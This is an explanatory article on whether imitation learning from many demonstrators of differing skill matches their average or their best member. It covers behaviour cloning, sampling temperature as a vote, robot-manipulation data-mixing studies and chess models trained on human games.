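# Does imitating many human demonstrators give the reliability of the best ones?

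## What it means to learn from many demonstrators

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a skill from recordings of others performing it. Engineers use it for tasks that people can demonstrate more easily than they can describe with rules or a numerical score, such as driving a car or grasping a cup. The recordings usually come from many people of differing skill. A system that learns from all of them might be as reliable as the best demonstrator, only as reliable as the average one, or more reliable than any of them. Researchers disagree about which to expect.

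### Demonstrations, policies and behaviour cloning

A demonstrator is a person whose recorded behaviour a system learns to copy. In an example from *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025), a person uses a keyboard to steer an agent through a three-dimensional scene. At every time step, a program stores the state of the scene (the agent's position and orientation, and the obstacles nearby) and the action the person chose. A demonstration is the sequence of situations and actions from one such run.

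The system learns a policy from the demonstrations, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy is commonly written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. For any one situation, the probabilities add up to 1. The policy is usually a neural network.

Behaviour cloning is the plainest way to get a policy from demonstrations, and Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, describe modern large-scale robot control as resting mainly on it and on related imitation methods. Training adjusts the network until it gives as much probability as possible to the actions that the demonstrators in fact took. With n demonstrations, where demonstration i has T_i steps, the objective is

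$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log \pi\left(a_t^{(i)} \mid s_t^{(i)}\right)$$

The logarithm turns a product of many probabilities into a sum. A recorded action that the policy gave almost no probability lowers that sum steeply, so training cannot ignore rare actions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that language-model training is based on the same objective, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

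Suppose the same situation occurs 100 times in the data, and the demonstrators went left 70 times and right 30 times. If p is the policy's probability of going left, training maximises 70 log p + 30 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.7. A policy with enough data and capacity therefore reproduces the frequencies in the recordings.

The formula has no term for whether an action worked. One consequence is that policies also learn the needless detours human operators sometimes take on the way to a successful grasp. In tests on physical robots reported in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026), policies trained on such recordings kept about 90 per cent of the extra path length.

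The theory of behaviour cloning allows for a flawed demonstrator, although textbook accounts can suggest otherwise. Santana writes that behaviour cloning assumes the expert acts optimally, whereas Foster and colleagues stress that the expert in their theory may follow any policy. The two statements are compatible because the theory bounds only how far the copy falls short of the demonstrator. Whether the copy is useful depends on whether the demonstrator acts well.

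With several demonstrators, it is no longer obvious whom the system is copying. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as copying one or more proficient agents "collectively referred to as the expert", but five people with different habits are not a single expert whom anyone could observe. The usual practice is pooled imitation, which is behaviour cloning on many people's demonstrations, all counted equally. The formula sums over every recording without identifying who made it, so someone who contributes 500 demonstrations has ten times the influence of someone who contributes 50, regardless of skill.

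### Why the data come from many people

The first reason to use many demonstrators is cost. Robot demonstrations mostly come from teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot remotely while it records. *Single-Controller Teleoperation and Multimodal Dataset Generation for a Mobile Manipulator* (2026) lists among the main difficulties of this method that it is expensive and slow. Spreading the work over many people with cheap equipment helps. In *COBALT*, Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) let volunteers control simulated robots from their own smartphones and gathered more than 7,500 demonstrations in five days from over 50 inexperienced operators in nine countries.

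Large datasets also need many demonstrators because one person can't record enough data. The Maniformer team draws on more than 200,000 hours of collection across over 20,000 tasks, which would take one person more than a century at 2,000 working hours a year. Many datasets also combine earlier ones. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into one format, with over a million recorded runs on 22 types of robot. Researchers have begun to pool medical data too. *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) combines 780 hours of data from several institutions, including 618 hours from surgical robots.

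Developers also want variety among demonstrators. *TRIP-Bag* (2026) reports tests of a portable teleoperation kit in which users split an egg with two robot arms. Although the room and settings were the same, each user brought the arms together in a different region of space. The kit's developers consider this an advantage because earlier work had found that diverse data make policies more robust.

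Demonstrators differ in skill as well as style. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations each from two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators. The weaker operators were slower, and differences in skill can also appear as unsteady movement or missed grasps. The researchers compared these 300 demonstrations with 200 from a single experienced operator. When the task was to fit a square nut over a rod, plain behaviour cloning succeeded in 79 per cent of trials after training on the single operator's demonstrations and in 53 per cent after training on the larger mixed set. On the easiest task, lifting a cube, both policies succeeded every time. The researchers think the overall gap most likely comes from a combination of poorer demonstrations and conflicting strategies,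 but the comparison cannot separate the two.

The training process often cannot take account of who did what, because the data no longer shows it. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting crowd-sourced datasets, includes an example of a dataset whose makers deliberately kept no link between individual contributors and their answers. The link can also be lost when contributions are merged. According to *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021), the most common practice with labelled data is to combine several people's labels into one and release only the result. For robot data, *Physical AI* (2026) advises collectors to keep each operator's anonymised identifier and level of training.

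A demonstrator's skill is harder to record than their identity, because someone has to measure it and it changes over time. The Maniformer team followed six operators for five to seven weeks, during which the operators went from roughly 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030. One person's recordings from the first and last weeks can differ as much as recordings from two different people. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) notes that a well-known collection of over 60,000 robot runs contains poor ones. Yet Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Imitating the Imperfect* that most existing methods treat all demonstrators as equally good or close to optimal.

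### Five demonstrators and three targets

A running example will help distinguish the possibilities. Five demonstrators, A to E, handle the same kind of case, and each contributes the same number of recordings. Each case requires one decision between a right action and a wrong one, and a demonstrator fails by choosing the wrong one. The figures are invented, but surgeons doing the same operation do differ widely in their complication rates.

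| Demonstrator | Failure rate | Failures in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10 |
| B | 2% | 20 |
| C | 5% | 50 |
| D | 10% | 100 |
| E | 12% | 120 |

"As good as the people it learned from" could mean three things here. It could mean matching the demonstrators' average failure rate of 6 per cent, although none of the five has that rate. It could mean matching the best demonstrator, A, who fails in 1 per cent of cases. Or it could mean taking the best action in every situation, which would mean no failures. A policy that failed in 0.5 per cent of cases would beat A but would still be wrong once in every 200 decisions.

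The gap between the best demonstrator and the best action grows when people are good at different things. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a cryptographer and a lawyer. Neither is the better adviser overall, but a system that answered cryptography questions like the cryptographer and legal questions like the lawyer would outdo both. The example of A to E cannot show this because it gives each person a single failure rate for all cases. It also ends each case after one decision, whereas in a real demonstration an early slip changes every later situation.

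### Average performance and reliability

Reliability is how rarely a performer fails over many cases, and a performer with a higher average score can be less reliable. Suppose an examiner marks two performers out of 100 on each case and gives zero for a failure. The first scores 90 on ordinary cases and fails once in 1,000, for an average of 89.9. The second scores 92 on ordinary cases and fails 20 times in 1,000, for an average of 90.2. The second has a slightly higher average but fails 20 times as often, so anyone who cares most about avoiding failures would choose the first.

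In chess, for example, a weak player may play reasonably well until one serious blunder at a key point, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) remark in *Transcendence*. Most of that player's moves would look respectable in a random sample.

Rare failures are also easy to miss in a test. Mandlekar and colleagues ran each policy 50 times per evaluation, which is sensible when success rates range from 20 to 100 per cent but would hardly distinguish A from B. Over 50 cases, A has a 61 per cent chance of no failures and B has a 36 per cent chance, so a test with no failures is weak evidence of which one is being tested. A study can therefore find that a policy matches its best demonstrator on typical cases without establishing whether it is as reliable.

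### Sampling temperature

A trained policy gives probabilities, and something still has to choose an action. The simplest method is to draw one at random according to those probabilities. Developers often alter the draw with a setting called the sampling temperature, written τ, which decides how far the policy favours its most probable action. The standard formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

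$$\pi_\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{b} \pi(b \mid s)^{1/\tau}}$$

A robot might learn three ways to pick up a mug from recordings in which people gripped the handle 50 per cent of the time, the rim 30 per cent and the body 20 per cent.

| Temperature | Handle | Rim | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
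| 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

At temperature 1 the policy acts with the frequencies it learned. As the temperature approaches zero it takes the most probable action every time. (Zhang and colleagues print a slightly different formula, with the probabilities themselves in an exponential; it gives other values at moderate temperatures and the same behaviour near zero.)

Lowering the temperature favours the most common action, which may not be the best one. If only the handle grip holds, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 cuts the robot's chance of choosing a grip that slips from 50 per cent to under 1 per cent. If only the rim grip holds, the same change cuts the robot's success rate from 30 per cent to almost zero.

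### Four views

On the averaging view, a policy that copies a group fails about as often as the group does on average, because it copies their mistakes along with their skill. On the voting view, the same policy at low temperature behaves like a majority vote and can fail less often than the best member. On the weighting view, training should first estimate how skilled each demonstrator is, then give the skilled ones more weight. On the feedback view, the learner must also act and find out what succeeds, because recordings alone are not enough.

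The averaging and voting views can agree on every detail of the training but differ on how the policy runs afterwards and on which cases the demonstrators get wrong. The failure rates of A to E don't show whether their mistakes overlap. If the five go wrong on different cases, they make scattered errors, so at most one of them is wrong in any given case and the other four outvote that one. If C, D and E go wrong on the same cases, those are shared errors, and a vote keeps them because the three form a majority.

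The weighting view depends on whether anyone can tell A from E. An expertise weight sets how much a person's actions count in training or in a vote, and it is only as good as the estimate of that person's skill. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) proposes estimating skill from the demonstrations and labels for who made each one, without any initial rankings. If those labels are missing, a developer can still try curation, which means scoring the demonstrations and removing the low-scoring ones before training. Curation depends on whether the flaws in a bad demonstration are visible.

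On the feedback view, the demonstrators' best action may not be the right target. A person might show a robot how to lift a spoon by the edge of its head, but the spoon may slip from the robot's gripper. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives this example and adds that even human experts can find it hard to predict which demonstrations will be unreliable to copy.

The more real demonstrators differ in reliability, the more this matters. If A to E each failed in 5 to 7 per cent of cases, the average demonstrator would be nearly as reliable as the best, and there would be little to gain from telling them apart.

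## The view that copying a group gives its average

Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical proof for the averaging view in Proposition 1 of their paper on when a model can outperform the people it learned from.

### The proof

Suppose k demonstrators face the same range of situations. For each recorded situation, chance picks one of them, all equally likely, and that person supplies the action. If π_i(a | s) is the probability that demonstrator i takes action a in situation s, the frequency of each action in the data is the average

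$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit them, behaviour cloning produces exactly this average. In a single situation, training maximises the sum of π̄(a | s) log π(a | s) over all actions. The value of that sum at π̄ is higher than its value at any other policy π by

$$\sum_{a} \bar{\pi}(a \mid s) \log \frac{\bar{\pi}(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

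This gap, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only if the two policies give every action the same probability.

Now let r(s, a) be a score for taking action a in situation s. A policy's expected reward is its average score over the situations it meets:

$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s, a)\right]$$

Each probability enters this formula only as a multiplier of a fixed score. Expected reward is therefore linear in the policy, which means that the reward of an average of policies is the average of their rewards:

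$$R(\bar{\pi}) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\pi_i) \le \max_{i} R(\pi_i)$$

So the copy never does better than the best demonstrator, and it matches the best one only if all the demonstrators are equally good.

More data from the same people or a larger model only brings the policy closer to the average, because the proof already allows for unlimited recordings and any network. The result holds even if the test cases are harder than the training cases, since the copy equals the average in every situation separately. It also holds for any reward, including one that counts only disasters. If one demonstrator in five causes a disaster once in 1,000 cases and the others never do, the copy causes one once in 5,000 cases.

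### Six times the best demonstrator's failure rate

For the five demonstrators A to E, the score can be 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. The copy then fails at the group's average rate of 6 per cent, or 60 times in 1,000 cases, compared with 10 times for A. It is more reliable than D and E but less so than A, B and C. It performs like a clinic that assigns each patient at random to one of five practitioners.

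The copy's expected number of failures doesn't depend on whether the five go wrong on the same cases. Suppose C, D and E each make one mistake. If all three make it on the same case, the copy has a 3 in 5 chance of failing there. If they make it on three different cases, the copy has a 1 in 5 chance of failing on each. The expected number of failures is 0.6 either way.

The argument still holds when demonstrators contribute unequal numbers of cases, but the average is then weighted towards those who contribute more. If E records 500 cases and the others 50 each, the copy fails in 9.9 per cent of cases, close to E's own rate of 12 per cent.

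The argument holds only if the mixture of demonstrators is the same in every situation. Suppose two kinds of case are equally common, and two specialists each fail in 2 per cent of their own kind and 20 per cent of the other. Each fails in 11 per cent of cases overall. If both record both kinds, the copy also fails in 11 per cent, but if each records only their own kind, it fails in 2 per cent, less often than either specialist. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it to later work. It could matter a good deal in practice, because people often record the cases they are good at.

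The proposition also covers only a policy that samples actions with the probabilities it learned, so it does not apply when the sampling temperature is lowered. It treats each decision separately, but small errors can compound over a long task. For a single decision with evenly mixed demonstrators, though, the averaging view is correct.

### Blending two good actions into a bad one

A copy can also do much worse than the average demonstrator if training averages the demonstrators' actions instead of the probabilities of those actions.

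Many robot actions are numbers, such as a steering angle. A simple way to learn them is to train a network to output one number, minimising the squared difference between that number and the demonstrator's. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, and half the demonstrators steer 20 degrees left while half steer 20 degrees right. An output of 20 degrees left is right for half the recordings and 40 degrees off for the rest, so its average squared error is 800. An output of straight ahead is 20 degrees off every time, so its average squared error is 400. Training therefore favours driving into the obstacle, although every demonstrator avoided it.

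The output with the lowest squared error is always the mean of the recorded actions. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a study of autonomous driving, points out that this mean need not match anything a demonstrator did. In an example from *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (2023), an agent gets a toy if the point it picks lies inside the toy's outline. When people choose different toys, the average point can land in the gap between the toys.

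Developers can avoid this with a policy that represents several modes, meaning separate clusters of likely actions. There are several ways to build one:

- The policy can divide each dimension of the action into bins and give every bin a probability. If it treats the dimensions independently, it may combine the sideways movement of one plan with the forward movement of another.
- It can sort all the recorded actions into a fixed number of typical ones and choose among those. This keeps the dimensions together but loses precision.
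- It can output a mixture of several bell curves, each with its own centre, which is the approach of *Behavior Transformers* (2022).
- It can start from random noise and turn the noise into an action in steps, as diffusion and flow-matching policies do. *MARS Policy* (2026) attributes the ability of flow matching to keep several modes to this random start, since different starting points can lead to different actions.

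None of these fully solves the problem. *MOSS* (2026) notes that modes can still become entangled or collapse in diffusion and flow-matching policies. A policy that keeps both modes goes left half the time and right the other half, as the demonstrators did. This brings it back up to the group's average, where Proposition 1 applies again.

Blending may also be rarer than the obstacle example suggests. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow-matching policies with squared-error policies on 28 common benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. The flow-matching policies were more than 5 per cent better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that demand high precision. In one benchmark, Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, and from some positions it can go round the block equally well on either side. At such a position, every action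 the researchers sampled from the flow-matching policy went to the same side. When the robot instead carried out the mean of 64 sampled actions, success on this task fell only from 97 to 95 per cent. If the policy's actions had formed two well-separated modes, success should have fallen much further. A possible reason, noted in *Diffusion-2BC*, is that a finite network may settle on one mode instead of the mean.

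Mandlekar and colleagues found a bigger effect with data from several operators. Their policies normally used a mixture of five bell curves. When they replaced the mixture with a single predicted action, success on multi-operator data fell substantially, by 58 per cent in relative terms on a task with two robot arms. So representing several modes probably matters for some pooled datasets, even if it doesn't explain most of the recent progress in robot control.

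### Operators of three skill grades

The same 2021 experiments, called robomimic after their software, directly tested how weaker demonstrators affect a policy. The six operators steered simulated robot arms with their smartphones while watching a video stream in a browser. The researchers labelled the two experienced operators "better", the two adequate ones "okay" and the two inexperienced ones "worse". On the nut-and-rod task, called Square, demonstrations averaged about 9 seconds for the better pair and 18 seconds for the worse pair.

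The researchers trained policies on each grade alone and on combinations of grades. Plain behaviour cloning chose each action from the current observation only. A second version used a recurrent network to carry information over ten time steps, or half a second.

| Training data for Square | Demonstrations | Plain behaviour cloning | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse pair | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
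| Okay pair | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Better pair | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Worse and okay | 200 | 28.7% | 55.3% |
| Worse and better | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Okay and better | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| All six operators | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

The plain policy's results roughly fit the averaging view. Adding the worse pair's recordings to the better pair's cut its success rate from 58.7 to 46.7 per cent, still higher than with the worse pair's recordings alone. Squared-error blending can't be the cause, because this policy also used a mixture of five bell curves.

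The same addition instead raised the success rate of the policy with memory from 66.0 to 73.3 per cent, higher than it achieved with either pair's recordings alone. Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that memory helps because people act on what they have already done as well as what they see at that instant, and a policy without memory has no access to past actions.

The comparison is seriously confounded because the combined set had 200 demonstrations and the better pair's set had 100. This makes the plain policy's result more striking, because its success fell despite twice the data. It is unclear whether the policy with memory learned anything useful from the weaker operators, or whether any extra 100 recordings would have helped as much or more. The experienced operator's data allow a rough comparison. According to the published robomimic figures reproduced in *The Relative Value of Demonstration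 Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026), using all 200 of that operator's recordings instead of half raised the success rate of the policy with memory from 67 to 84 per cent, a gain of 17 points, compared with 7 from adding 100 recordings by the worse pair. The 7-point gain is uncertain, because each figure is an average of three training runs and the runs on the combined set varied by about 6 points.

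These experiments also differ greatly from the conditions of Proposition 1. All the recordings by the better and worse pairs end with the nut on the rod, so a perfect copy of either pair would succeed nearly every time. The best policy trained on these recordings succeeded 73 per cent of the time. The robomimic results measure how hard each person's recordings are to learn from, which is related to skill, but they don't measure the effect of copying that person's failures.

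### The same recordings with the amount of data held fixed

Guo and colleagues removed the confound in November 2026. They took the recordings of the better and worse pairs and trained policies with memory on sets of equal size, all from one pair or half from each. They also let each attempt run for up to 200 seconds, where robomimic had stopped at 25. With 100 demonstrations in every set, the results on Square were:

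| Training data | Success within 25 seconds | Success within 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Better pair only | 55% | 57% |
| Half from each pair | 38% | 47% |
| Worse pair only | 35% | 52% |

The mixture did worse than the average of the two pairs, which was 45 per cent at the shorter limit and about 55 per cent at the longer one. Within 100 seconds it did worse than the worse pair alone. The results at the longer limit also show that much of the weaker operators' apparent lack of skill on this task was slowness, since policies trained on their recordings often succeeded, but late. On a second task, moving a can between bins, most of the gap remained when the policies had more time.

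Guo and colleagues measured the effect of mixing by how many extra recordings it required. With a 25-second limit, about 62 recordings by the worse pair gave the same success rate as 40 by the better pair. If every recording kept that value in a mixture, a half-and-half set would need to be 1.22 times as large as a set from the better pair to match its success rate. It needed to be 13 per cent larger than that. One possible explanation was that slow recordings are longer and so supply more of the training examples, 66 per cent of them in the half-and-half set. But when the researchers retrained the policies so that every recording counted equally, the mixed set still needed to be 14 per cent larger than predicted.

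Something besides the weaker operators' lower skill makes a mixture hard to learn from. Even pooling the two better operators hurt performance. With 40 demonstrations, policies trained on one of them alone had about 1.8 times the odds of success of a policy trained on both. The effect also depended on which operators were paired. One better operator combined badly with one of the worse operators, while the other better operator and the other worse one did better together than their separate results predicted. Clashing habits would explain this pattern more easily than differences in skill.

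A developer still has reason to keep the weaker recordings. In four comparisons, Guo and colleagues added recordings by the worse pair to an equal number by the better pair, and success rose every time. Adding 40 to 40 raised success about as much as adding 18 more recordings by the better pair would have. The robomimic gain for policies with memory was therefore probably real, and it came from having more data. Adding poor demonstrations to a small set of good ones can raise success, even though replacing good ones with poor ones lowers it. Proposition 1 does not account for the gain from adding them because it assumes unlimited data.

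### Differences between operators in larger datasets

Robomimic's 300 recordings per task are few by current standards. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, studied the effect of differences between operators in AgiBot World, a collection of over a million recordings on one type of two-armed robot. They regard variety in the path an operator takes as useful and variety in speed as harmful.

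Differences in speed cause problems because these policies predict a short sequence of future actions at once. If two operators follow the same path and one moves twice as fast, the data pairs the same starting situation with two different sequences, one covering twice the distance. Shi and colleagues trained a small network to predict the typical speed in each situation, then stretched or compressed the recorded sequences to match it without changing the paths.

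They tested this on four household tasks, such as pouring water and folding shorts, and scored each attempt from 0 to 1 by how many steps the robot completed. Evening out the speeds raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53. Using 2.5 times as much data in the first stage of training gave the same improvement. The score for pouring water rose most, from 0.20 to 0.32.

This supports, on a far larger dataset, the finding that differences between operators harm performance in themselves. But AgiBot World used skilled operators and checked their recordings, and Shi and colleagues did not grade the operators, so their results cannot show whether a policy trained on such data performs more like the best operator or the average one.

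Their correction also averages. The network that predicts speed minimises squared error, so it learns the operators' mean speed, just as the steering policy learned the mean angle. The mean does no harm here, because a speed between two workable speeds usually works too, while a direction between two safe directions may lead into the obstacle. Shi and colleagues note that the method would fail in tasks such as table tennis, where the speed of movement is part of the skill.

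## The view that copying a group can beat its best member

According to the voting view, a policy that always takes its most probable action can fail less often than any of its demonstrators, without any change to its training. Proposition 1 does not cover policies run at a lower sampling temperature, such as this one.

### Why the most probable action is a vote

In each situation, the pooled policy gives an action the average of the probabilities that the demonstrators give it. If each demonstrator always responds to the same situation in the same way, this average is the share of demonstrators who take the action. For example, if four out of five drivers brake at a certain junction, the policy learns to brake with probability 80 per cent, and as the temperature approaches zero, that probability rises towards 100 per cent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, lowering the temperature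 towards zero concentrates the policy on the most probable action, or divides the probability equally among actions that tie for first.

Taking the most common action in the pooled demonstrations differs from a vote on each person's usual choice, because the pool reflects how often each person chooses each action. Suppose three demonstrators choose the wrong action 51 per cent of the time and the other two always choose the right one. A vote would go 3 to 2 for the wrong action, but its probability in the pool is only 30.6 per cent, so the policy takes the right one. With more than two options, the right action doesn't need a majority, as long as it is more common than each of the others.

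People who record more cases get more votes. If E records 500 cases and A to D record 50 each, E holds 71 per cent of the vote and wins every disagreement. The policy then fails in 12 per cent of cases, as E does, compared with 9.9 per cent if it sampled.

### The vote among the five demonstrators

Now let A to E contribute equally and make independent errors, so that one person's mistake on a case makes the others no more or less likely to get it wrong. The vote fails only when at least three of the five are wrong together. The likeliest trio is C, D and E, and the chance that those three are wrong while A and B are right is

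$$0.05 \times 0.10 \times 0.12 \times 0.99 \times 0.98 \approx 0.00058$$

Adding every other combination of three or more gives 0.00128, or about 0.13 per cent. A, the best demonstrator, fails in 1 per cent of cases, so the vote fails about an eighth as often.

Most of this improvement arrives before the temperature reaches zero:

| Temperature | Failures in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 23.5 |
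| 0.25 | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Near 0 | 1.3 |

The policy becomes more reliable than A at a temperature of about 0.32.

Even when errors are independent, the vote can do worse than the best member. If A fails in 1 per cent of cases and the other four each fail in 20 per cent, the vote fails in 2.9 per cent, nearly three times as often as A, because A has only one vote in five and the others are wrong together too often. The vote also doesn't help where several demonstrators share an error.

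The calculation assumes that each person is either always right or always wrong in a given situation, but people also slip at random. If all five people's failures were random slips, equally likely in every situation, the wrong action would have a probability of 6 per cent everywhere. It would never be the most probable action, so with enough recordings the policy would make no mistakes. Voting can therefore remove random slips completely, but it removes a person's consistent mistakes only where enough of the others disagree.

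### Three propositions

Zhang and colleagues define transcendence as a model earning a higher expected reward than the best of its demonstrators. Their Proposition 2 states that this happens at every temperature below some threshold if and only if it happens when the model always takes its most probable action. In the example of A to E, the threshold is 0.32. The most probable action is the one that wins the demonstrators' vote, so transcendence at low temperatures depends on whether following the vote earns more than the best demonstrator does. The proposition does not show when that is true.

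Propositions 3 and 4 describe two cases in which a copy can beat the best demonstrator. In Proposition 3, a single demonstrator usually acts optimally but sometimes picks any available action at random. The best action is still this person's most common choice in every situation, so a copy sampled at low temperature does better than the person. This doesn't require a group, because the copy is in effect taking a vote among one person's repeated attempts.

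Proposition 4 concerns specialists. Each is perfect on their own kind of case and picks at random on all others, and all of them record every kind. With five specialists and ten possible actions, one specialist always chooses the right action and the other four choose it a tenth of the time. Its probability in the pool is

$$\frac{1}{5} + \frac{4}{5} \times \frac{1}{10} = 28\%$$

Each wrong action has a probability of 8 per cent. If the five kinds of case are equally common, each specialist is right 28 per cent of the time, and so is a policy that samples actions from these probabilities. A policy that takes the most probable action is always right.

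Both proofs rely on errors being spread evenly over all the options. People outside their field rarely guess this way. They are more likely to choose a plausible option, and others outside the field may find the same one plausible.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which experts made consistent mistakes instead. Five simulated experts sorted data into ten classes, each using their own slightly wrong boundaries. A simple model learned from 10,000 examples, each labelled by a randomly chosen expert. It beat the best expert when the temperature was low and the experts differed widely. But the setting that made the experts more different also made them less accurate, so it is unclear how much of the model's advantage came from their diversity and how much from their being easier to beat.

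A copy can also avoid some of its demonstrators' errors without any change in temperature. Proposition 1 assumes a network that can fit any pattern, including every demonstrator's mistakes, but real networks can't. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) summarises a theory of models that learn from a weaker supervisor, in which the student inherits the supervisor's errors where the two represent the task in the same way and reduces them elsewhere.

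### Chess models that learned from weak players

Chess allows a direct test because ratings put players and programs on one scale. A player with a 200-point advantage should score about 76 per cent of the points in a match. Zhang and colleagues took roughly a billion games from Lichess, a free chess website, and trained networks with 50 million parameters to continue the written record of a game. One network was trained only on games by players rated under 1000, a second on games by players under 1300 and a third on games by players under 1500. The networks were given only the text of the moves, without the board or the rules.

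Each network then played 100 games against each of three strength levels of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks reached a rating of about 1500, which was about 500 and 200 points, respectively, above the strongest players they had learned from. At temperature 1 they did not surpass those players, as Proposition 1 predicts. The third network did not surpass the strongest players it had learned from at any temperature.

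To find where the improvement came from, the researchers examined 100 games that the first network played at near-zero temperature. For each move, they used Stockfish to estimate the network's chance of winning and compared it with the average over 100 alternative moves sampled at temperature 1. The lower temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, from 37.8 to just under 40 per cent. Most of this gain came from relatively few positions, in some of which the chance rose by more than 5 points. This pattern would be expected if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders. The share of moves that were Stockfish's first choice rose from 23 to only 30 per cent, so the network was still not an expert.

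The earlier Maia project noticed the same effect. It trained nine neural networks, each on Lichess players of one level between 1100 and 1900. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report that each network plays above the level of its players. They compare Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes tend to average out, but say it still makes many human-like blunders. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), the research paper on Maia, any two of the networks chose the same move in 65 to 79 per cent of positions, so the difference in strength between levels comes from a minority of positions. This fits the finding that voting helps most in a few positions.

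### Why the gain disappeared at 1500

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's result to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. If so, voting removes less scattered error as the players improve. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general reason that most tasks have few optimal solutions but many mediocre ones.

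The researchers checked this by measuring how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. They used entropy, which is zero if everyone plays the same move and highest if all legal moves are equally common. Average entropy fell with each increase in the rating limit. This is fairly weak support for the explanation because there were only three datasets, and positions that recur so often come mostly from openings and endgames, while most middlegame positions occur once. Entropy also counts variety among equally good moves, where voting can't improve play.

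*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) suggests that a network of this size that never sees the board can play well above the level the third network reached, if it learns from better players. The paper tested a new chess model against older ones, with every model playing its most probable legal move. The new model beat the third network, which was limited to players under 1500, by 363 rating points. It beat Chess-GPT, another text-based network of the same size but trained without a rating limit, by only 166. The difference of roughly 200 points counts against the explanation that 1500 is the limit for such a network.

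The same comparison shows how much the choice of demonstrators can matter. Badanin's model learned only from players rated 1800 or higher and won 163 of its 200 games against the network that had learned from weaker players. It was also four times as large, so the margin can't be credited entirely to better demonstrators. Still, taking a vote among weak players fell far short of learning from strong ones.

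### Copies of strong players

Networks that copy strong players often fail to match them, let alone surpass them. Allie, a network with 355 million parameters, learned from 91 million Lichess games and takes both players' ratings as input. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested several versions of Allie against people on Lichess.

| Version of Allie | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
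|---|---|---|
| Samples moves at temperature 1, imitating the opponent's level | 1134 | 2136 |
| Plays its most probable move, imitating a 2500-rated player | 1799 | 2260 |
| Searches ahead, imitating the opponent's level | 1196 | 2528 |

The first version's result against weak players fits the averaging view, because a network that imitates 1100-rated players and samples its moves performs like one of them. Against 2500-rated players, taking the most probable move gave a performance 124 points higher than sampling did. But this was still 240 points below the players it was imitating. (The figure of 1799 doesn't show that voting turns 1100-rated players into an 1800-rated one, because that version was imitating 2500-rated players throughout.)

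Proposition 1 cannot explain a shortfall this large, since a perfect copy would perform at 2500 even without a vote. The likely reason is that strong players calculate several moves ahead, and a network that answers in one step can't reliably reproduce the result. The version with search closed the gap by exploring possible continuations, and it searched longer in positions where it predicted that a person would think longer. It judged those continuations by predicting who would win, which it had learned to do from human game results that behaviour cloning doesn't use.

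Copying the best individuals does not reliably solve this problem. Badanin continued training his model on the pooled games of players rated 2200 or higher, then made 14 further versions, each tuned to the games of one top player. All 14 were rated within 40 points of the pooled version. The copy of Hikaru Nakamura improved most at predicting its player's moves but also lost the most strength, dropping from 1890 to 1850. These ratings come from games against a weakened Stockfish and are not comparable with the players' own, but they show that copying a better player more closely does not necessarily make a model play better.

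A network that plays like a weak player may still contain the information it needs to play well. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a single network that learned from players of all levels and takes the rating to imitate as an input. They collected more than a million positions in which its most probable move was a blunder at the lowest rating setting and the best move at the highest. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96 per cent accurate whichever rating the network was imitating.

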